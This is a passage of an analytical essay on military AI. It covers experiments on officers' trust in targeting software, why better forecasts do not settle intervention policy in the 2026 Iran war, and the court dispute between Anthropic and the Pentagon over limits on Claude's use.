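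The cadets knew far more about AI than the public did. But when Kahn and colleagues compared individuals in the two samples, those who knew more about AI did not make significantly fewer errors. A short course on AI may therefore not teach whatever protected the cadets.

Cadets did consider how thoroughly an adviser had been tested, which was useful information. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when a note said the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when it said testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference. The young members of the public responded about equally to all four kinds of adviser.

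This is sensible if the notes are true. In the experiment, however, the researchers varied the accuracy of the advice at random, so an adviser described as "well-tested" was no more likely to be right. An army whose officers respond to such assurances needs to make sure suppliers don't exaggerate them.

### When people can check for themselves

An Australian experiment found even less deference to AI. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets to act as the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon protecting a reconnaissance team. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone appeared near the team. The cadets could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed this only after they had positively identified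 hostile intent.

Some clips had boxes and labels like those of Athena AI, an object-recognition tool, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels detectably changed the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets were confident enough in what they saw to ignore the software.

The experiment included 972 decisions in total, so it could easily have missed a change of a few percentage points. It also tested labels that identified objects, whereas the order to fire depended on intent. Cadets had learned in their briefing that civilians in the area carried weapons, so even a correct label for a rifle would not have been enough to decide whether to shoot.

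In both experiments, participants could check the machine's advice by looking at the screen. Analysts can't check many real targets this way. They may have only a blurred shape under camouflage, or a database entry that somebody else wrote years ago. The harder West Point rounds most resembled this situation, but the main analysis leaves them out. A plan is even harder to check at a glance, as the players in the Army War College's Pacific exercise found.

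The West Point cadets also had to give their own answer before they saw any advice. A Maven operator sees the yellow box first, which may influence how she interprets the image beneath it. An army could copy the experiment by hiding the software's label until the reviewer has recorded what she thinks the building is. This would take time and be impractical to do for every target, but it would give her a judgment of her own to compare with the label.

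### Strikes that could kill civilians

*Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) is the largest of these studies and the closest to a real targeting decision. It ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of an AI decision support system that a military uses for targeting. According to the abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, it found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike was likely to cause a lot of collateral damage.

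*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what is almost certainly the same study, which Shereshevsky, a legal scholar, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

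The researchers had not assumed this result. In the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they asked whether participants would defer to AI because it seemed objective or prefer human analysts because it was unclear who would answer for a machine's errors.

The link with civilian harm is the first sign in these experiments of people applying values as well as weighing evidence. A constant level of distrust in machines could produce the same pattern, so the link doesn't necessarily mean that officers distrust machines more when lives are at stake. Suppose an officer thinks a site is 94 percent likely to be military if a report comes from a human analyst, and 88 percent likely if the same report comes from software. She considers a mistaken strike four times as bad as a correct one is good, so her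 threshold for approving a strike is 80 percent, and she approves it in both cases.

Now suppose that bystanders would probably die even if the site is military, which cuts the gain from a correct strike from B to 0.4B. Her threshold rises to 4/(0.4 + 4), or 91 percent. She still approves the strike if the report comes from the analyst, but not if it comes from the software. She distrusts the software no more than before, but her distrust now changes her decision because the threshold lies between her two estimates.

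An officer's distrust of a machine's report may be justified. The Maven figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that the software identified objects less accurately than human analysts did. An officer who had read them would have good reason to discount the report, and it would be unfair to call this aversion. To prove aversion, researchers would have to show that the software was at least as accurate as the analysts and that participants knew it.

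The outcome of a human check may also depend partly on who does the checking. According to a reader of the paper who commented on Schneier's post, men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

### Whether explanations help

Adding explanations to the software's recommendations reduced aversion to them in the Israeli study, and the abstract reports "more thoughtful evaluations". Shereshevsky says that more detailed information eliminated the gap between software and human officers. The commenter on Schneier's post says these details were three pieces of source data for each strike. Source data is more useful than a general account of how an algorithm works, because an officer can compare the sources with each other and with what she already knows.

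But a higher approval rate isn't always better. Suppose software recommends 100 strikes, 90 on military sites and 10 on civilian ones. The last column shows the result for the bolder commander, who loses 9B for each civilian site.

| | Military sites approved | Civilian sites approved | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 6 | +16B |
| Explanation that helps officers find errors | 85 | 3 | +58B |
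| Explanation that only persuades | 85 | 9 | +4B |

Both kinds of explanation raise the number of approvals, so both seem to reduce aversion, but the merely persuasive kind leaves the commander worse off than no explanation would. Researchers can tell the two apart by attaching explanations to recommendations they know are wrong and counting how many people approve.

Outside the military, a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The methods that best reduced automation bias made people question the output and verify it independently. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) also cites studies in which explanations strengthened people's existing beliefs.

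Source data can also mislead, because a person or a program has to select it. At Minab, a display of three sources might have shown the official database entry and two later reviews that relied on it, and an officer could have become more confident because all three agreed.

### What senior officers say they trust

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed a more senior group about their trust in AI in October 2023. They were officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are candidates to become generals and admirals. He used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a scenario at random to estimate how much each one matters. Each officer rated nine scenarios in which the US Army used a new AI technology in a large war. The nine features he varied included the technology's purpose and precision, who regulated it, and how many civilians died.

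On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), average trust was 0.59 for AI with moderate precision, 0.62 for substantial precision and 0.70 for maximum precision. The officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) and protecting forces (0.66) than for strikes. They also preferred AI that left people some control and that followed international rules. Overall, they seem mildly trusting rather than sceptical, since average trust was above the midpoint even at the lowest level of precision. In an earlier commentary, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) had instead written that service members question the merits of teaming up with machines.

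Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but the scenarios described technology on a battlefield. He argues that officers consider similar factors at every level of war. That is plausible, but the survey doesn't test it.

The survey also stated how precise the AI was, which officers would rarely know for certain in practice. An officer with no general bias in favour of machines would still trust a system too much if it overstated its own accuracy, as the experimental Air Force program did.

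### From an experiment to a targeting cell

These results seem to conflict with reports from Gaza of officers approving targets in about 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues favour the account of Lavender that blames commanders' policies more than hurried operators. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and analysts' fatigue probably combined to produce such quick checks. On either account, soldiers who distrust software in a calm experiment might still approve its targets within seconds during a war.

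Volume and fatigue are hard to reproduce in a survey. The West Point test had ten scored rounds, and the whole survey took a median of 12 minutes. At the 86 seconds per target calculated earlier, a reviewer gets through about 500 targets in a 12-hour shift.

The system's mistakes are also much rarer in real work, which makes them easier to miss. About half the advice at West Point was wrong, whereas 2.7 percent of the flagged sites in the earlier classifier example were civilian. At that rate, a reviewer has a 76 percent chance of seeing no mistakes in her first ten targets. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review finding that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. More accurate software could therefore make reviewers less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

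Orders can have the same effect as bias. If a commander tells reviewers to accept the software's list unless they see an obvious problem, a reviewer who doubts the list may approve it anyway. Kahn and colleagues would blame the people who wrote the procedure rather than the reviewer's psychology. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would not help much unless the commander also changed the order.

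Even careful reviewers may do little to limit the total number of strikes. Shereshevsky imagines a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. If officers approved 90 percent of the human list and only half of the AI list, they would approve 90 strikes a year without AI and more than 9,000 with it.

Shereshevsky and his co-author Yuval Shany worry about this even if every strike is lawful. The law permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back, partly because they couldn't find or strike everything. They consider, as one response, a rule presuming that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit. Shereshevsky warns that such a rule could encourage the defending side to place more of its forces among civilians.

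People can correct their trust in a system only if they learn how its advice turned out. Parakh and Feigh studied this with 26 video-game players who commanded a carrier group. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another how many to use for attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and received a score at the end. They changed their approach more after bad games than after good ones, but they often blamed the wrong adviser.

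The study is small, and its players weren't soldiers, but the same problem is worse in war. A force that learns of a mistaken strike months later may be unable to tell whether the image classifier, the database or the program that ranked the targets was at fault, and it could come to distrust a part that worked.

None of the experiments measured what people do when the software gives no warning. At West Point, participants who received no recommendation had no chance to change their answers, so the researchers could observe only the mistake of following bad advice. According to the reports about Central Command, staff made a different mistake when they took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Researchers could test for this mistake by giving officers a list of targets with some out-of-date records, having the software flag only half of the outdated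 ones, and counting how many of the others the officers find.

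## Why a forecast does not settle a policy

Officers can weigh every machine recommendation sensibly and still carry out a bad policy, so whether better prediction helps governments choose better policies is a separate question. Suppose a forecasting system with an excellent record gives a 70 percent chance that rebels, backed by a hostile neighbour, will overthrow an allied government within a year unless the United States intervenes. To decide whether to send help, the president also needs to know how much that would reduce the risk, how the rebels and their backer would respond, and what the ally's survival is worth.

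### What intervention would change

The forecast gives the chance of collapse if the United States stays out. The case for going in depends on how far intervention would lower that chance. If the president values the ally's survival at 100 points, the most that intervention could be worth is:

| Chance of collapse with intervention | Change from 70 percent | Most that intervention is worth |
|---|---|---|
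| 40% | 30 points lower | 30 |
| 65% | 5 points lower | 5 |
| 75% | 5 points higher | Nothing |

The last row is possible because foreign troops can cost a government support at home.

A list of allies ranked by risk is a poor guide to where to send help. An ally with a 95 percent chance of falling may be beyond saving, while help might cut another ally's risk from 40 percent to 5 percent.

Past interventions can mislead too, because governments don't choose at random where to intervene. In this invented record of 100 crises, they intervened mostly in the grave ones:

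| | Allies that fell with intervention | Allies that fell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Grave crises | 24 of 30 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Mild crises | 2 of 10 (20%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| All crises | 26 of 40 (65%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |

Intervention lowered the risk by 10 points in both kinds of crisis, although the totals in the bottom row make it look harmful. A program trained on those totals could forecast better by treating intervention as a sign that an ally was in trouble, but it would give bad advice about whether to intervene. Analysts can correct for this by comparing similar crises, but only if somebody recorded what made them similar. If presidents tend to help allied leaders who privately convince them that they will keep fighting, the data may contain no record of those assurances.

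The same mistake is possible with real crisis data. In *Revenge of the Experts*, Rao (2026) takes figures from the International Crisis Behavior project. Since 1945, crises that began with violence have led to serious clashes or full-scale war about 61 percent of the time. The figure is 19 percent for crises that began with a nonviolent military move, such as a mobilisation, and 23 percent for those that began with verbal, political or economic acts. These figures don't show that a government could make war less likely by mobilising troops instead of issuing a statement, because governments choose their opening moves to suit the crisis. They do support Rao's use of the opening move as a clue to where a crisis is heading.

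Acting on a forecast also makes it harder to check. If the United States intervenes and the ally survives, nobody can tell whether it would have survived anyway. Forecasters can score predictions of what happens without intervention only when governments stay out, and those cases may differ from the ones where governments are tempted to act.

### How the adversary would respond

Suppose analysts estimate that an air campaign against rebels would work better than sending military trainers, if the rebels carried on as before. But rebels under air attack could hide among civilians and move at night, and their backer could send more weapons.

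| | Chance of collapse if the rebels carry on as before | Chance of collapse after they adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Air campaign | 35% | 60% |
| Trainers | 45% | 50% |

A president who looked only at the first column would send aircraft, although trainers would do more good in the end. Averaging the responses of past rebels isn't enough to fill in the second column, because these rebels will choose whatever response suits them and may try something new. Goldfarb and Lindsay's point that enemies change the problem matters even more for a government than for a gunner, because a government can't easily bring home troops it has sent, while a gunner can switch targets in minutes.

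The ally may adapt as well. If its leaders expect a rescue, they may put off reforms that would have won back public support.

An adversary can also respond somewhere else. Luttwak (2026), in *Iran has humiliated America's military*, counts 650 Iranian missiles aimed at Israel by 20 April and hundreds more at five Gulf states. His figures for individual countries add up to more than his total of 1,471, so the exact numbers are doubtful. Iran says it aims at American bases in the region, not at its neighbours. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's exported oil passes. A perfect forecast of how many launchers the United States would destroy would not have covered either response.

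Even an adversary who agrees to stop may start again. Rao points out that a concession made now can't guarantee cooperation once power or alliances shift. Rao therefore advises analysts to look for actions, such as troop movements, rather than announcements, which are easy to make. In the example, if the neighbour withdrew its advisers, that would be better evidence than a promise to stop helping the rebels.

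### What the ally's survival is worth

Suppose everyone now agrees that trainers would cut the risk from 70 percent to 50. Let q₀ be the chance of collapse without intervention and q₁ the chance with it. V is the value of the ally's survival, K is the cost of the operation in lives and money, r is the extra chance of a wider war, and W is the harm such a war would do. Intervention is worthwhile if

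(q₀ − q₁)V > K + rW.

With V at 100 and K at 10, the left side is 20 and the right side is 10 + rW. If a wider war would be 20 times as bad as losing the ally, W is 2,000 and the two sides are equal when r is 0.5 percent. The president should send trainers if the extra risk is 0.2 percent and keep them at home if it is 1 percent. Distinguishing between those two risks from experience would take hundreds of similar interventions, which no country has on record. Rao's finding that 17 percent of crises since 1945 reached full-scale war doesn't help much, because r is only the change in risk that intervention causes. That change could be negative if the ally's collapse would encourage the neighbour to attack another country.

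Better prediction would still be useful. If the true chance of collapse without help were 60 percent, the expected gain from trainers would fall from 20 percentage points to 10, and the operation would break even only if there were no risk of a wider war.

Using single numbers for V and K also hides disagreements about what to count. Suppose the ally's collapse would kill 20,000 of its people, while the operation would kill 50 Americans and cost $4 billion. Cutting the risk of collapse by 20 percentage points would save 4,000 of the ally's people on average. If all lives count equally, the operation costs about $1 million for each life it saves, which many people would consider well worth paying. A president who valued one American life more than 80 foreign ones would reject the operation even if it cost no money.

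### Whose values count

So far, one president has supplied all the values, but in practice several people and institutions have a say, and they can disagree even if they accept the same forecast. In the table, everyone agrees that trainers would cut the risk of collapse by 20 points and raise the risk of a wider war by 1 point.

| | Value of the ally's survival | Cost of the operation | Harm from a wider war | Net value of intervening |
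|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ally's government | 500 | 5 | 1,000 | +85 |
| The president | 100 | 10 | 500 | +5 |
| The US commander | 100 | 20 | 500 | −5 |
| A majority in Congress | 60 | 10 | 500 | −3 |
| A neighbouring ally with US bases | 100 | 5 | 3,000 | −15 |

The commander assigns a larger loss because the trainers would be unavailable for other missions. The neighbouring ally fears that a wider war would begin on its territory. Adding up the last column wouldn't settle the matter, because each party assigns points on its own scale. Somebody has to decide how much each party's wishes count, and constitutions and treaties settle only part of that.

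A legislature may not even have a single ranking of the options. Suppose Congress has three blocs of equal size:

- The first prefers an air campaign, then trainers, then staying out.
- The second prefers trainers, then staying out, then an air campaign.
- The third would rather stay out, but if the country must fight, it prefers an air campaign to a slow training mission.

Two of the three blocs prefer air strikes to trainers, two prefer trainers to staying out, and two prefer staying out to air strikes. Whichever option Congress picks, a majority would prefer another. The result depends on the order of the votes, a problem that the French mathematician Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Software could predict every vote correctly and still not find the option that Congress wants, because Congress as a whole has no preferred option.

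The United States and Israel, both fighting Iran, have disagreed in public, and in March 2026 The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era in battlefield AI?* described growing friction between them. According to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*, the Associated Press reported in early December that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had been close to ordering new strikes but held off when he could not get American support. His office called the report false. His opponents at home noted that renewed fighting could let him form an emergency government and delay his departure from office. If they are right about his motives, he and Washington could disagree about new strikes even if they agreed on every estimate of what the strikes would destroy.

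Lawmakers also have their own priorities. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus opinion article, says that a House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to software that influences target development. Meanwhile, the White House was pressing for faster deployment.

### Vague aims and changing aims

Leaders often have good reasons to leave their aims vague. If the president in the example promises to "help our friends stand", people who want to crush the rebels and people who want a ceasefire can both support her. If she named the least she would accept, the hostile neighbour would know how little it had to offer. A less respectable reason is that nobody can prove she failed to achieve an aim she never specified.

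Vague agreements are easier to reach but may be harder to keep. Luttwak complained that the June deal between the United States and Iran was vague on its key points. Infokava's *Iran in Doha* (2026) reports that the deal halted the fighting only briefly and collapsed within weeks. The vagueness may have contributed to the collapse, but the two sides might never have agreed to a more precise text.

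Staff who configure targeting software have to turn "stand" into something they can count, perhaps the length of road the ally controls or the number of rebel vehicles destroyed. In doing so, they settle a question the president deliberately left open, and she probably does not know they have done it.

Aims also change during a war, and a program with the old settings can then do harm while appearing to succeed. Suppose staff gave it 10 points for each bridge it helps destroy, but the president now wants a ceasefire under which food convoys can cross the 12 bridges that remain, so destroying one does 15 points of harm. If the army followed the program's recommendations and destroyed all 12, its measure of progress would rise by 120 points while it did 180 points of harm. Regular reviews of the settings would help if the reviewers knew the aim had changed, but a president who has changed her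 mind quietly may not want to tell them.

Less than a month into the Iran war, The Week was describing shifting justifications and unclear end goals. Mann (2026), in *How Trump Lost the Iran War in Every Way Possible*, accuses Trump of continuously redefining victory. Mann is an openly hostile critic, but what the two sides were mainly fighting over did change. By autumn it was a strait that had been open before the war, so reopening it could not have been one of the original aims.

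This problem is older than AI. O'Connor (2026) points out in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American objectives also shifted in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq.

### What the strikes on Iran achieved

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, with roughly 1,000 targets, moved at more than twice the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon counts 13,000 strikes over 38 days, though O'Connor gives the same total for the first month.

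The political results were much less impressive. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son succeeded him and the government survived. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, reportedly told Washington that the US military had mostly exhausted its list of targets in Iran. In late November O'Connor found no conclusive outcome, and Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and oil tankers. On 4 December Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions, with no exceptions.

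Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, blames confusion about the software's purpose. He told O'Connor that armies mainly use these systems to produce as many valuable targets as possible. The systems don't address the larger question of whether more strikes bring strategic success. In his view, "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the war didn't bear this out.

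The exhausted target list is good evidence for the first half of his argument, because the United States would have won by July if striking the listed targets had been enough. Faster software would not have changed that. Kane and Chaudhry report that Maven's managers now claim a pace of 5,000 targets a day. At that pace, US forces could have struck all 13,000 in under three days and then faced the same political problem. The second half of his argument, about what leaders believed, is harder to verify from outside. Cooper said in March that AI helped commanders make smarter decisions faster than the enemy could react, but that claim was about operations, not how the war would end.

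The administration says its strategy is working and has declared victory many times. By December, Trump was arguing that the United States needed neither a deal nor more military action, because its blockade of Iranian ports was enough. CBS News reports that US forces had redirected at least 163 vessels. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, in *بزشكيان يتحدث عن الحل السلمي.. إيران تتمسك بالشروط السبعة*, the US Treasury says it sanctioned more than 280 people, organisations and ships in 100 days and that Iran has loaded no oil onto ships since 25 August. A Treasury official called Iran's growing attacks on ships a desperate reaction and said time was on America's side.

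This may turn out to be right, since economic pressure often takes longer than bombing. But it would be a success for the blockade and sanctions, and would support the fast air campaign only if the strikes had weakened Iran enough to make the blockade work. The claim about desperation is also hard to test. If more attacks mean that Iran is desperate and fewer mean that it is giving up, no number of attacks could count against the policy.

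One war can't show how much AI contributed to the result, because nobody can fight it again without AI. The result also has several other possible explanations. Luttwak blames an American unwillingness to risk soldiers' lives. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, sees another failure of strategic air power, "even AI-aided". CNA's April commentary *Iran is ending the dream of remote-controlled war* notes that American planners had long expected any serious attempt to topple the regime quickly to require ground troops, because Iran is large and mountainous and keeps many of its weapons in bunkers. If any of these explanations is correct, the war would probably have reached much the same result without AI, only more slowly.

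The Week notes that US forces had also used Claude in a smaller operation, the seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That operation had a narrow aim and achieved it. Two cases are very weak evidence, but they fit the idea that the aim matters more than the software.

AI could still have affected the outcome by making the war look less damaging beforehand. The CNA commentary suggests that detailed targeting packages may have given leaders the impression of low risk, which means a lower K in the formula above. An operation that cuts an ally's risk of collapse by 5 points is worth doing only if K is below 5. If K is really 10, but the president sees an estimate of 4 that covers the air strikes and leaves out a closed strait, the president wrongly chooses war.

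The forecasts that Trump received before the war would help to show whether a bad prediction led him to attack. If analysts told him that the regime would probably survive and he attacked anyway, better prediction would have made no difference. If they told him that it would quickly collapse, their prediction was wrong. Neither the forecasts nor his reasons for attacking appear to be public.

### A supplier and a government

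On 27 February 2026, the day before the war began, the US government broke with Anthropic after the company refused to drop two limits on how the Pentagon could use its model, Claude. Claude would go on to help rank US targets in the war. The dispute adds Anthropic to the parties whose values might count.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out how it began. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It gave a different reason for each:

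- **Autonomous warfare.** Anthropic said that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. This is largely a claim about prediction, which tests could support or refute, although someone would still have to decide how reliable is reliable enough.
- **Mass surveillance.** Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This is mainly a claim about values, and a more accurate model would make the concern more serious.

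Hegseth called these concerns understandable at a meeting on 24 February, but said no supplier could hold a veto over the Pentagon. He and Trump argued that military decisions belong to the president and the leaders he appoints. The government also feared that Claude might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. At a hearing in May, its lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government that distrusted the model could stop buying it.

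The government went much further. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results under different laws.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. appeals court, 25 September |
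|---|---|---|
| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | It can't access or change a model once the Pentagon has it | It can build restrictions into a model during training |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She noted that the day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official had written to the company that "we are very close here". That message is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

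In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority of a U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit panel applied a 2018 supply-chain law and held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk, because Anthropic's restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing some tasks that government users requested. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but said that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her objection that contractors would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk becoming an official national security threat. She wrote that Congress had been worried about sabotage by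 foreign adversaries, not about an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

The two courts' findings about control conflict less than their results do. A company can be unable to interfere with a model already in use and still shape the next one before delivering it. According to Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*, Anthropic accused the government of switching its argument during the case from the worry about models in use to the worry about future ones. The government asked the judges to defer to its "predictive national-security assessments", so the designation, too, was a policy based on a forecast. Even if Anthropic was likely to add new restrictions, the Pentagon had to choose between testing each model, cancelling the contract and blacklisting the company.

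The government has a good argument that it should decide how the country fights. Voters can remove a president but not a supplier, and an army with eight AI suppliers could face eight sets of limits. But it doesn't follow that a company must sell its product on any terms. Anthropic is well placed to say where its model fails, but it has no special authority to decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow. "All lawful uses" is also a loose limit because, as Lyngaas reports, the law places no explicit limits on where commanders may use AI in choosing targets.

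Neither side's preferred terms would have settled the purpose of the Iran war. Anthropic's restrictions didn't cover recommending targets to officers who then approved them, and the company said it had never objected to a particular military operation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court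 has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision appears to have been made public by early December. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while other federal agencies may use it.

A victory for Anthropic might not restore its limits. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that restrict how it uses their technology. Kane and Chaudhry see problems with leaving such decisions to private companies, but they think the Pentagon's weak testing undermines its claim to be the sole judge of appropriate use. They warn that the Pentagon now has an incentive to choose the suppliers that impose the fewest limits, while it can't independently check what any of them deliver.
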